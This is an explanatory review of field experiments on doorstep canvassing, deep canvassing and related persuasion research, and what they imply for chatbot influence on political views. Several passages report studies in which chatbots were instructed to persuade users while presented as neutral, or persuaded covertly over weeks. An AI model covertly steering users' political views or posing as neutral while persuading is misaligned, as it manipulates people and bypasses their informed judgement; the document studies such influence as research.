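# What field experiments on one-to-one persuasion predict about conversational AI influence

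## One-to-one persuasion and how its effects are measured

One-to-one persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by talking with them privately. Campaign volunteers do it on doorsteps, counsellors in consulting rooms, and religious recruiters over dinner. In the 2020s, conversational AI systems, or chatbots, began to do it too. They run on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) and can discuss almost any subject with any number of people at once, for as long as each person wants. A stranger at the door can sometimes change a person's mind, which raises the question of how much influence a chatbot could have.

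*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was better at changing attitudes than laypeople and elite competitive debaters, and that it also outperformed professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who were trying to raise real money for charity. But the conversations were typed, which removes much of what a canvasser can use in person, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Research on human persuaders is a better starting point for predicting AI's influence in ordinary life, because much of it took place there.

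Four bodies of that research matter here, and they differ a good deal in how far they can show cause and effect.

Campaign canvassing has the longest experimental record. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* recounts that the political scientist Samuel Eldersveld randomly assigned mail, phone calls and visits to households in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in work published in 1956. Randomised trials now dominate the field.

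Deep canvassing is a longer doorstep or phone conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgement. Randomised trials have also tested it, though fewer of them. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven US locations.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a behaviour, such as heavy drinking. Many randomised trials have tested the method as a whole. Claims about which part of it changes behaviour rely more on studies of recorded sessions, in which researchers observed what clients said and later did but controlled neither.

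Research on recruitment to cults (the popular word for small, demanding and often controversial religious groups, which many scholars call new religious movements) is mostly observational. Sociologists have attended meetings, interviewed members and former members, and tracked who joined. If recruits already had friends in the group, it is hard to tell from observation alone whether friendship drew them in or the same temperament led them to both the friends and the faith.

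### What counts as persuasion

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some measure of freedom. This definition excludes failed attempts and accidental influence. It also excludes threats, because coercion works by removing the freedom to refuse.

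Scholars disagree about whether deception counts as persuasion. McKenna places manipulation outside persuasion, alongside coercion and indoctrination, because the manipulator bypasses the target's freedom. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. They treat deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

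The wider usage fits the experiments better because a survey records the same change in opinion whether the claim that caused it was true or invented. A measured "persuasive effect" therefore includes the effect of any deception, which researchers can separate from that of honest persuasion only by checking what the persuader said.

O'Keefe's requirement of intention is also hard to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of persuasive AI outputs and consider whether an output is likely to shape, reinforce or change users' beliefs, preferences or behaviour. In most experiments this is hardly a problem, because a researcher has instructed the system to persuade and the intention is the researcher's.

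Mobilisation, unlike persuasion, means getting people to act on views they already hold, as when a canvasser reminds a committed supporter to vote. A campaign can be good at one and poor at the other. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, accept that campaigns can raise turnout, but their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate is zero.

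### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Psychologists use "attitude" for a general evaluation of something, such as a person or a policy, as favourable or unfavourable. A stated intention is what people say they will do, and behaviour is what they then do. Behaviour is usually the hardest of the three to observe. In the United States, officials publish who voted, so studies of turnout can use public records, as Nickerson (2005) notes in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*. But the ballot is secret, so studies of candidate choice mostly rely on what voters tell surveys.

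Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitude, intention and action separately. After a conversation with an AI model about a real petition, UK participants rated their support for it and said whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button to sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they finished every step.

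The size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. With so few data points, both studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But exploratory analyses suggest that the effects differed because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. The same conversations thus persuaded one group and mobilised another, and an experiment that records only attitudes would miss the mobilisation.

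### The placebo-controlled canvass

Sending canvassers to a random half of a list and then surveying everyone on it is a poor way to measure the effect of a doorstep conversation, because most people do not come to the door and most do not answer surveys. Researchers also cannot simply compare people who had the conversation with people who did not, because those who open the door to strangers differ from those who don't.

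Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, describe a design that addresses most of these problems. In a canvassing study, it works as follows.

1. The researchers write to registered voters and invite them to an online survey. It includes several questions on the attitude at issue, which they later combine into one index, and it collects email addresses.
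2. They randomly assign the people who complete this baseline survey to a treatment group or a placebo group.
3. Canvassers visit both groups with no mention of the survey. They ask for the person on their list, who comes to the door and confirms their name before either script begins.
4. The canvasser then holds either the persuasive conversation or a placebo conversation on an unrelated topic, such as recycling.
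5. The researchers email follow-up surveys to everyone who came to the door in either group. The surveys look like a continuation of the first one and unrelated to the visit, so that respondents have little reason to give the answer the canvasser wanted. Repeating them over weeks or months measures durability, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a stated later date.

Identifying people at the door makes the comparison fair because nobody has heard either message yet. Both groups consist of people who were at home and willing to open the door and give their name. A 2016 experiment in Miami on attitudes toward transgender people followed this design, with recycling as the placebo. So did Broockman and colleagues' trial of a canvass on abortion, which found a precisely estimated effect of zero.

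According to Nickerson, the placebo must not affect the outcome, it must reach the same kinds of people as the treatment, and the same kinds of people must drop out of both groups. A placebo that meets one condition can fail another. For a test of a political documentary, Nickerson suggests that the placebo group might watch *Shakespeare in Love*. The film is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but the people who sit through a romantic comedy differ from those who sit through a political documentary. This is less of a problem for doorstep conversations, because people either answer the door or don't before the topic comes up.

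The design cannot show how persuasion would affect people who never open the door or never fill in surveys. Broockman and colleagues assume in their worked examples that 7 percent of the voters invited will answer the first survey. They found their online respondents about as representative as a telephone sample, or more so, though telephone samples are a modest standard.

### Everyone assigned, or only those reached

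Every such experiment yields two effects that should not be confused. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. The effect among those reached (the complier average causal effect) is the average effect on only the people the treatment reached, or would have reached had they been assigned to it.

Suppose a campaign assigns 1,000 people to a visit, and 250 answer the door. The conversation raises support by 4 points among those 250 and has no effect on the other 750, who never heard it. The average effect over all 1,000, called the intention-to-treat effect, is (250 × 4 + 750 × 0) ÷ 1,000, or 1 point. Dividing this by the share reached, 1 ÷ 0.25, recovers the 4-point effect among those who answered. The division is valid only if assignment affects support through the conversation and in no other way, which is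 a reasonable assumption when people didn't hear the knock.

Both numbers are correct, but a party deciding whether to pay for canvassers needs the 1, while a psychologist studying the effect of the conversation itself needs the 4.

Low contact rates also make effects much harder to detect, and a placebo reduces this problem. Suppose *N* people are in the experiment, half in each group, canvassers reach a share *A* of those they try, and *σ²* is the variance of the outcome. Without a placebo, the variance of the estimated effect among those reached is roughly 4*σ²*/(*NA²*). With one, it is 4*σ²*/(*NA*). If canvassers reach a quarter of the list, the placebo design gets the same precision from a quarter as many people, because it drops the people canvassers did not reach, who add only noise, from both groups. Adding the baseline survey, the index of several questions and the online format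 saves even more. In one example, Broockman and colleagues put the running cost of a conventional canvassing experiment at over $1,000,000 and of the full design at about $20,000.

Nickerson describes a 2002 experiment in Denver in which environmental activists visited some households to encourage voting and others to encourage recycling. Rain and absent volunteers ruined most of the plan, and canvassers reached only 283 people about voting and 273 about recycling. Turnout was 48 percent in the voting group and 39 percent in the recycling group, a 9-point effect with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 4 points. When Nickerson used unvisited households in the same neighbourhoods as the comparison, the standard error rose to 10 points, too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

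### Three units that do not convert

Researchers report effects in at least three units. Points on a scale, often from 0 to 100, measure how far the average answer moved. An effect in standard deviations, written *d*, is that movement divided by the spread of people's answers, which lets readers compare studies that use different scales. Percentage points of support measure how many more people in every hundred counted as supporters.

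The same shift can look large in one unit and small in another. A 5-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale is 0.2 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of 25, and 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10. A change in percentage points depends on where people started. For example, a conversation might add 2 points to everyone's score on a scale where anything above 50 counts as support. Support then rises by 15 percentage points if 15 in every hundred people started at 49 or 50, and not at all if nobody did.

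Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report one result in several units. A single openly persuasive chatbot conversation about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points of support for a specific monthly payment. Hidden persuasion in the same experiment had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point. The open conversation's effect was therefore about ten times as large in standard deviations and about twenty times as large in percentage points. Chance explains some of this discrepancy, since the 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. The measures also use different questions. The standard deviations come from an index of three questions, while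 the percentage points come from just one of them, with answers grouped into support and everything else. The 21 points can't be compared directly with a 10-point movement on a 0 to 100 scale in another study, because the first is a change in the share of people who support a policy and the second is how far attitudes moved on the scale.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants receive the treatment inside a questionnaire. Field experiments, which are randomised trials in the setting where the behaviour normally occurs, are rarer largely because they cost more. Broockman and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations could cost under $500 in a survey experiment and over $1,000,000 in a conventional field experiment.

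Survey experiments and field experiments measure different effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it, both of which are necessary for persuasion. Survey experiments pay participants to see the message, so nearly everyone receives it, and the result is in practice an effect among those reached. In a field experiment, both steps are left to chance and people's own choices. If a chatbot conversation moves people by 10 points but only one user in fifty would have it, the average effect across all users is 0.2 points.

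Velez and colleagues give reasons for caution about treating survey results as an upper limit on a chatbot's influence. Participants in a survey experiment are paid to talk once with an unfamiliar chatbot. A chatbot in daily use has advantages that this setting leaves out, because it may know a good deal about its user, may have earned some trust, and can return to a subject for weeks.

### When a human mechanism transfers to AI

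The claim that a persuasion mechanism transfers from humans to AI has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. For example, finding that a canvasser changed minds by listening does not establish that a chatbot would.

- **The mechanism causes change among humans.** A randomised trial of a whole conversation shows that the conversation worked. To show that the listening worked, somebody has to vary the listening and hold the rest steady. Few studies do, and the observational work on cults cannot.
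- **An AI system can supply it.** Patience and facts are easy for a chatbot. A true story from its own life is not, since it has none to tell, and an invented one would be deception.
- **An experiment with AI reproduces the effect.** The best such test would have a placebo conversation, a measure of behaviour and a follow-up some weeks later, and would take place in ordinary use.

A mechanism can fail at any of these points. An AI system may also persuade in a way no human could, by producing more factual claims in ten minutes than a canvasser could recall in an evening. In that case, the human trials are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

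## Ordinary campaign canvassing and its effect on votes

Most campaign canvassing is short and scripted. A volunteer or paid worker knocks on a door or phones, asks a question or two, makes the case for a candidate and moves on. The scripts of Working America, which Kalla and Broockman describe as the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation, are typical. In 2015 and 2016 its canvassers confirmed the voter's name, then asked which issue was most urgent for the family and which candidate the voter would choose that day. They explained that the organisation belonged to no party and summarised its findings on the candidates' economic records. These conversations included little of the exchange of personal stories that defines deep canvassing.

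Visits like these are better at getting people to vote than at changing whom they vote for.

### Turnout

In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. They randomly assigned some people to be encouraged to vote, without favoring any party, through a visit, phone call or mail, and others to receive no contact. They reported in 2000 that visits raised turnout by around 9 percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Mail had a slight effect and phone calls had none.

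Later experiments pointed to smaller gains. In North Carolina in 2016, a Working America canvass raised turnout by about 2 points. Kalla and Broockman calculate that this is 43 percent more than Green and Gerber's 2015 pooling of doorstep experiments would predict, which implies a predicted gain of between 1 and 2 points for a canvass of that kind. In *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016), Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues combined experiments from six European countries and found a smaller average effect than in the United States.

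Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, suggest why canvassing changes turnout more easily than candidate choice. Nearly everyone approves of voting, so a canvasser who encourages it can appeal to a social norm. People disagree about whom to vote for, and many Americans consider that choice private, so they may ignore a pitch for a candidate.

### Forty-nine experiments on candidate choice

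Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that credibly isolated the effect of campaign mail, calls, visits, leaflets or advertising on Americans' choice of candidate. They found 40, most of them randomised trials. Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign reached, so low contact rates are not the main reason their estimates are small.

In general elections, contact in the last two months changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. At the best estimate, contact persuades about one voter in 800, and at the most optimistic, one in 175. Experiments that randomised whole precincts (the small areas for which officials report results) averaged −0.02 points, so inaccurate survey answers do not seem to explain the small effect.

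Evidence on face-to-face and phone contact was thin, however. The average effect in the eight earlier studies close to an election was −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies with Working America. Seven were randomised experiments with placebo conversations. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters whom canvassers contacted and voters they did not, which is weaker evidence.

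Four of the experiments measured support in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Their pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction. Combining the new studies with the earlier ones on personal contact gives an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain the result, because the same organisation's visits in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Earlier pitches from other canvassers don't explain it either, because the vast majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

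Kalla and Broockman argue instead that voters in a general election have little left to learn from a campaign. By election day they have encountered the main arguments in the news and retained the ones they care about. Most can also infer from the party label which candidate shares their views. A canvasser who brings up the economy adds one more consideration to a decision that the label has largely settled.

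If this is right, persuasion should work better where ballots carry no competing party labels. On ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, the average effect was 4.5 points, but the interval of −1.4 to 10.4 includes zero. A small test in North Carolina is also consistent with this. Canvassers left leaflets about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race and a partisan race for governor, and only the Supreme Court leaflets had a statistically significant effect.

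### The two exceptions

Experiments did find effects close to a few general elections, when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign spent heavily to find the voters who would care. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, many of whom did not realise that their Republican senator's support for it was inconsistent. The group sent mail only to these voters and moved the vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina, an experiment suggested that leaflets attacking the governor's support for a law on transgender people's bathroom use won over Black voters and put off white voters. Working America then dropped many white voters from its list. Kalla and Broockman warn that these results could be flukes, and few campaigns can afford an experiment to find out whom to visit.

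The other exception was early contact. Four studies measured the effect of a campaign's persuasion soon afterwards and again later, and three of them also tested the same approach close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
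| Television advertising, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are distinguishable from zero. The television effect was gone within a week. The later estimates have standard errors of 1 to 4 points, so no single study rules out a small lasting effect, but together the studies make a large one unlikely. The timing of the survey also matters, since the first measurement in Ohio, taken alone, would have led a researcher to report that canvassing wins Senate votes.

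These experiments mostly measure the effect of one contact at a time, so they cannot rule out that many effects too small to detect add up over a whole campaign.

### The French campaign

A much larger experiment, reported in Pons's *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), came to a different conclusion. It studied François Hollande's 2012 French presidential campaign, in which some 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors. According to *Winning votes, one conversation at a time* (2018), an American Economic Association interview with Pons, a typical conversation lasted three to five minutes.

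The campaign was large enough to randomise precincts instead of individuals, so researchers could measure its effects with official results instead of surveys. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France* that visits had no effect on turnout but raised Hollande's vote share by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. Pons estimates that the visits accounted for a quarter of Hollande's 3.2-point margin of victory, or 0.8 points. Because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, a national shift of 0.4 points from Nicolas Sarkozy to Hollande would be enough to produce that effect.

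The effect also seems to have lasted. One month later, Socialist candidates for parliament did 0.94 points better in the first round and 0.73 in the second, and in the 2014 European elections the gain was 0.37 points. Pons told AEA that the effect persisted almost entirely after a month and by about half after two years. The drop from about 3 points in the presidential election to under 1 a month later looks much steeper than that. The most likely explanation is that the presidential figures measure the effect of actual visits, while the later ones measure the effect of assigning a precinct to be visited, which is smaller because canvassers did not reach everyone.

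The main weakness is that local activists often ignored the random assignment. They followed it in only 791 of 3,260 territories, and the results come from the 4,674 precincts in those territories, which had 5.02 million voters. J-PAL reports no significant effect on any outcome when the analysis includes every territory. This is not strong evidence against canvassing, because activists who visit comparison precincts and skip assigned ones shrink the measured difference between the two groups. But the territories that followed the assignment may also have had better canvassers, and the claim about Hollande's margin applies their result to all five million doors canvassed nationwide.

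### Why France might differ

Chance probably does not explain the whole gap, since both presidential estimates lie above the American interval for personal contact. Several differences between the studies could contribute to it.

Voters' unfamiliarity with a candidate does not seem to be enough on its own for canvassing to change their votes. Hollande had never been president, so voters may have had more to learn about him than about an incumbent. But the American experiments included candidates for state legislatures, who are usually far more obscure, and Kalla and Broockman found no average effect at any level of government.

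Official precinct results avoid survey errors and capture any influence a persuaded voter has on family and neighbours. But the American experiments that used precinct results also found no effect, so the method of measurement cannot explain much about the findings.

The novelty of the visits is a more promising explanation. Canvassing was rare in France, and people who opened the door were surprised to find a campaigner there. French law also requires broadcasters to give candidates equal coverage. Pons told AEA that such an unusual effort may have signalled that Hollande was a capable candidate who cared what voters thought. The voting pattern is consistent with this. J-PAL reports that Hollande's gains came from Sarkozy and another mainstream-right candidate, with no change for the left, centre or far right. This suggests that undecided voters revised their opinion of Hollande but not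 their views on policy. The novelty explanation remains an interpretation, because nobody randomised how novel the visits were.

Enough voters were probably undecided for canvassing to affect their votes. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) used surveys from 62 elections in 10 countries and found that 17 to 29 percent of voters make up their minds in the last two months before an election.

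The French result does not hold across Europe. In 2014, Cantoni and Pons randomly assigned 26,000 Italian voters to receive a visit from a council candidate, a visit from a candidate's supporters, or no visit (*Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*). Supporters' visits raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Candidates who canvassed gained votes only at the expense of others on their own list.

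Pons was also one of the three national directors of the canvass, according to The Journalist's Resource, and Kalla and Broockman advised Working America without pay. Their insider roles allowed these researchers to randomise real campaigns, but also make an independent replication in France more desirable, particularly now that canvassing is no longer new there.

### A canvass that may have backfired

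Bailey and colleagues studied 56,000 Wisconsin voters whom a liberal group had chosen as persuadable in October 2008. The group randomly assigned each voter to one of the possible combinations of visits, calls and mail supporting Barack Obama, including no contact. The doorstep script had a ten-sentence message on the economy for anyone who did not strongly support either candidate. A telephone survey then recorded the preferences of 12,442 people.

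Among those who answered, support for Obama was 1.6 points lower in the group assigned to visits, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Adjusting for people who did not answer gave an estimate of −1.9 points under each of two methods. The interval was −2.9 to −0.8 under one method, but the estimate was not statistically significant at the conventional level under the other.

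The adjustments are necessary because the visits changed who took the survey. People who had never voted before were 3.9 points less likely to respond if the group had assigned them to a visit, while some more regular voters became more likely to respond. Bailey and colleagues used official turnout records to show how this can bias the results. Visits had no detectable effect on turnout across all 56,000 people, but analyzing only the survey respondents would have shown a spurious gain of 1.5 points.

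The evidence for a backlash is weak. Canvassers reached only 20 percent of the people on their list. If the leaflets they left at other doors had no effect, a fall of 1.9 points across everyone assigned implies a fall of more than 9 points among those reached. That is a large effect for a ten-sentence script about the economy. Kalla and Broockman give the larger estimate an interval from −19.8 to 1.0, and they find that results across the general-election studies vary no more than expected by chance. The experiment is better evidence that the canvass failed to help Obama and that an unwanted political conversation can make people avoid the next stranger who calls.

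### What this predicts for chatbots

Kalla and Broockman's explanation does not depend on the persuader being human. Voters who already know which party to support, and who hear the other side's case every day, should be hard to move with one more argument. If this also holds for chatbots, they should have little effect on a presidential race between familiar candidates and more on a ballot measure, and any effect early in the campaign should fade. Chatbots could reach voters far more cheaply than canvassers do, but their total effect would still depend on how much each conversation changes votes.

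*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a test of chatbot persuasion before the 2024 US election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot arguing for one candidate or the other. The chatbot had access to their answers and could search the internet. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the candidates again and said how they would vote if the election were that day.

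Similar experiments followed ahead of the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and another covered a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table shows the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, it includes only the standard chatbot, not versions that had to avoid facts or personalisation.

| Contest | Participants | Gap on the 0–100 scale | Gap in stated vote, percentage points |
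|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 | – |

These gaps overstate the effect of a single chatbot. The candidate experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison, so a gap of 2.9 points combines the effects of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. The Massachusetts experiment included a control chatbot for people with strong views. Compared with that control, a chatbot in favour of legalisation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and one against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points.

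The effect was smallest in the US presidential race and largest on a ballot measure with no candidates, which fits the prediction from canvassing. Canada and Poland fit less well, because the gaps there were around 10 points even though voters also had party labels and rival campaigns. Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were both newcomers to electoral politics, so voters may have had more to learn about them. Lin and colleagues did not vary how well people knew the candidates, so their experiments cannot confirm this.

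The conditions also favoured the chatbot. American participants were told it was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned only afterwards that the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. Canvassers, by contrast, say at the outset which organisation sent them. Participants also gave their second rating in the same session, whereas Kalla and Broockman's follow-up surveys looked unrelated to the visit. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside an experiment can avoid such a chatbot and that many other messages compete for their attention.

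David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the US effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than expected from campaign advertising. That comparison depends on when researchers measure advertising's effect. Early mail and television advertising also moved the vote by 3 to 5 points in surveys taken soon afterwards, but those effects had disappeared by the next survey.

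Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent responded. People whose preference had shifted during the conversation kept about a third of that shift, or a quarter if everyone who failed to respond had returned to their original view. But this analysis follows individuals who changed, and some may have changed for reasons unrelated to which chatbot they met. Comparing the two randomised groups directly avoids this problem but is less precise. In that comparison, 26 percent of the original gap in candidate preference remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The remaining gap was roughly 0.75 points between opposing chatbots, or less than 0.4 points for each. In stated votes, a gap of 3.0 points remained for Harris and none for Trump.

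These figures measure stated preferences, not votes. Someone can move several points on the preference scale and still back the same candidate. The question about how people would vote that day is a closer measure, and Americans' answers to it shifted by a few points. But they were answering about a hypothetical election, minutes after a one-sided conversation, and would hear from the other side again before the real one.

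## Deep canvassing, stories and listening

The *Deep Canvass Institute 2021 2023 Impact Report*, published by People's Action, a network of community organisations, traces deep canvassing to 2009. Marriage equality had by then lost 28 straight ballot votes, and organisers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center began visiting people who had voted against it to see whether a conversation could change their minds. The method that developed from those visits combines personal stories with patient listening. A chatbot can listen for as long as someone wants to talk, but it has no personal stories, so how persuasive it could be with this method depends on which of the two changes people's minds.

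### The steps of a deep canvass

Scripts vary, but the canvasses tested in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, by Kalla and Broockman, followed roughly the same order.

1. The canvasser asks how the voter feels about a policy and what considerations the voter sees on each side.
2. The canvasser listens with interest and expresses no negative judgement, even if the voter says something hostile.
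3. The two exchange stories. In a canvass about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about their own immigration. They also asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it.
4. The canvasser asks questions that encourage the voter to connect these stories to the policy and to say the connection aloud.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
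6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's view, and why.

In one filmed conversation about transgender rights, a woman talked about feeling different and being picked on at work. The canvasser described facing discrimination for being gay, then pointed out that a new law would help people with similar experiences. The woman said she would vote for it.

Voters may give an answer like hers out of politeness, so the trials rely on follow-up surveys instead. The conversations last about ten minutes on average and also include ordinary arguments (step 5), so a trial of the whole conversation cannot show whether the stories, the listening or the arguments made the difference.

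### A fabricated study and its replacement

In December 2014, *Science* published what looked like the first strong evidence for the Los Angeles method. Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, who had co-run the New Haven turnout experiment, reported that one conversation with a gay canvasser raised support for same-sex marriage for months.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to run a similar study, but their survey response rates were far below those LaCour had reported. The survey company LaCour had named did not recognise the project. With the statistician Peter Aronow, they also found that the answers to the opening survey closely matched an existing national dataset. LaCour stood by the findings but could not produce the original data. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* withdrew the article in May 2015.

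Broockman and Kalla's own experiment appeared in the same journal in 2016. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and the Los Angeles centre and a local group, SAVE, feared a backlash. Of 68,378 voters invited by mail, 1,825 completed the opening survey. Fifty-six canvassers then visited them, and the 501 people who came to the door had either the deep canvass or a placebo conversation about recycling.

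The deep canvass raised people's warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the people canvassed remained more accepting in every survey up to three months later. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

The evidence on the anti-discrimination law itself is less clear. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference in support between the canvassed and placebo groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onward. Support was then 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale in the canvassed group. Broockman and Kalla had registered this reasoning before running the survey, which makes it more credible than an explanation made up afterwards. An attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained.

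### Why stories might lower resistance

Kalla and Broockman expected stories to work because of how people protect their self-image. Someone who changes their mind about a group of people has to admit a mistake, and may end up at odds with a party or community they are proud to belong to. Giving way to a stranger can also feel like a loss of independence. People therefore have reasons to reject even a good argument.

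Listeners have less to reject in a story than in an argument. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but it is harder to argue with an account of what happened to the canvasser's friend. Earlier psychological research also found that people tend to see stories as less manipulative than arguments and become less critical when absorbed in one.

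Listening should help for a different reason. A voter who doesn't expect to be condemned has less need to defend their original view. If the canvasser then asks the right questions, the voter may even make the case for the other side, much as a client does in motivational interviewing.

This theory predicts that a doorstep conversation will persuade less if the canvasser keeps the arguments and drops the stories.

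### Stories against arguments alone

Kalla and Broockman tested the prediction in late 2018, while immigration was a major issue in the midterm elections. Community organisations canvassed central Tennessee and California's Fresno and Orange counties. They randomly assigned voters to a full deep canvass, a shorter version with the arguments but not the stories, or a brief placebo conversation.

Two further experiments, in four other US cities in 2016, concerned transgender people. In one, some canvassers played a video on their phones in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilets, until other customers stepped in. Half of the voters assigned to see the video were also assigned to exchange personal stories. In the other, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by phone.

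The table shows effects on a combined index of prejudice and policy attitudes, averaged over all follow-up surveys. The last column covers only people who got as far as giving their first opinion on the policy.

| Conversation | Average length (minutes) | Intention-to-treat effect (*d*) | Effect among those who began (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
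| Immigrants, arguments alone | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, video and personal stories | 10.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 6.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The effect of arguments alone is the only one that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also differs significantly from the effect of the full immigration canvass. This second comparison matters more, because two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. The result for arguments alone fits the poor record of ordinary canvassing, although chatbots have since changed minds with facts, perhaps because they can supply so many.

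The effect of the full immigration canvass also lasted unusually long. On policy attitudes, it was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 in the final survey, an average of four and a half months after the visit. President Trump was campaigning against unauthorised immigrants for part of that time.

The effects are small, however. People who had the full conversation strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies in the surveys, compared with 29 percent in the placebo group. The share they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that the conversations were better at strengthening support than at creating it.

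The full canvass also lasted twice as long as the version without stories, so the extra time might have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the time with more arguments would have introduced another difference. They also point out that the longer of the two video conversations was no more effective than the shorter one. A more serious limitation is that voters had been telling stories too, so dropping the stories also removed much of the listening, and the experiment tests the two together.

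None of the later canvasses had as large an effect as the one in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had predicted smaller effects in the video experiment because the organisations had less practice with long conversations. Chance may also have contributed, since the first successful trial of a method often overestimates its effect.

Deep canvassing has also produced weaker results when used to build support for reducing the number of people in jail. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports a placebo-controlled field experiment in which canvassers explicitly discussed racism in the criminal legal system in half of the deep canvassing conversations. Both versions increased support for the policy a week later, but the effects had limited durability after people saw an opposing message and at six months.

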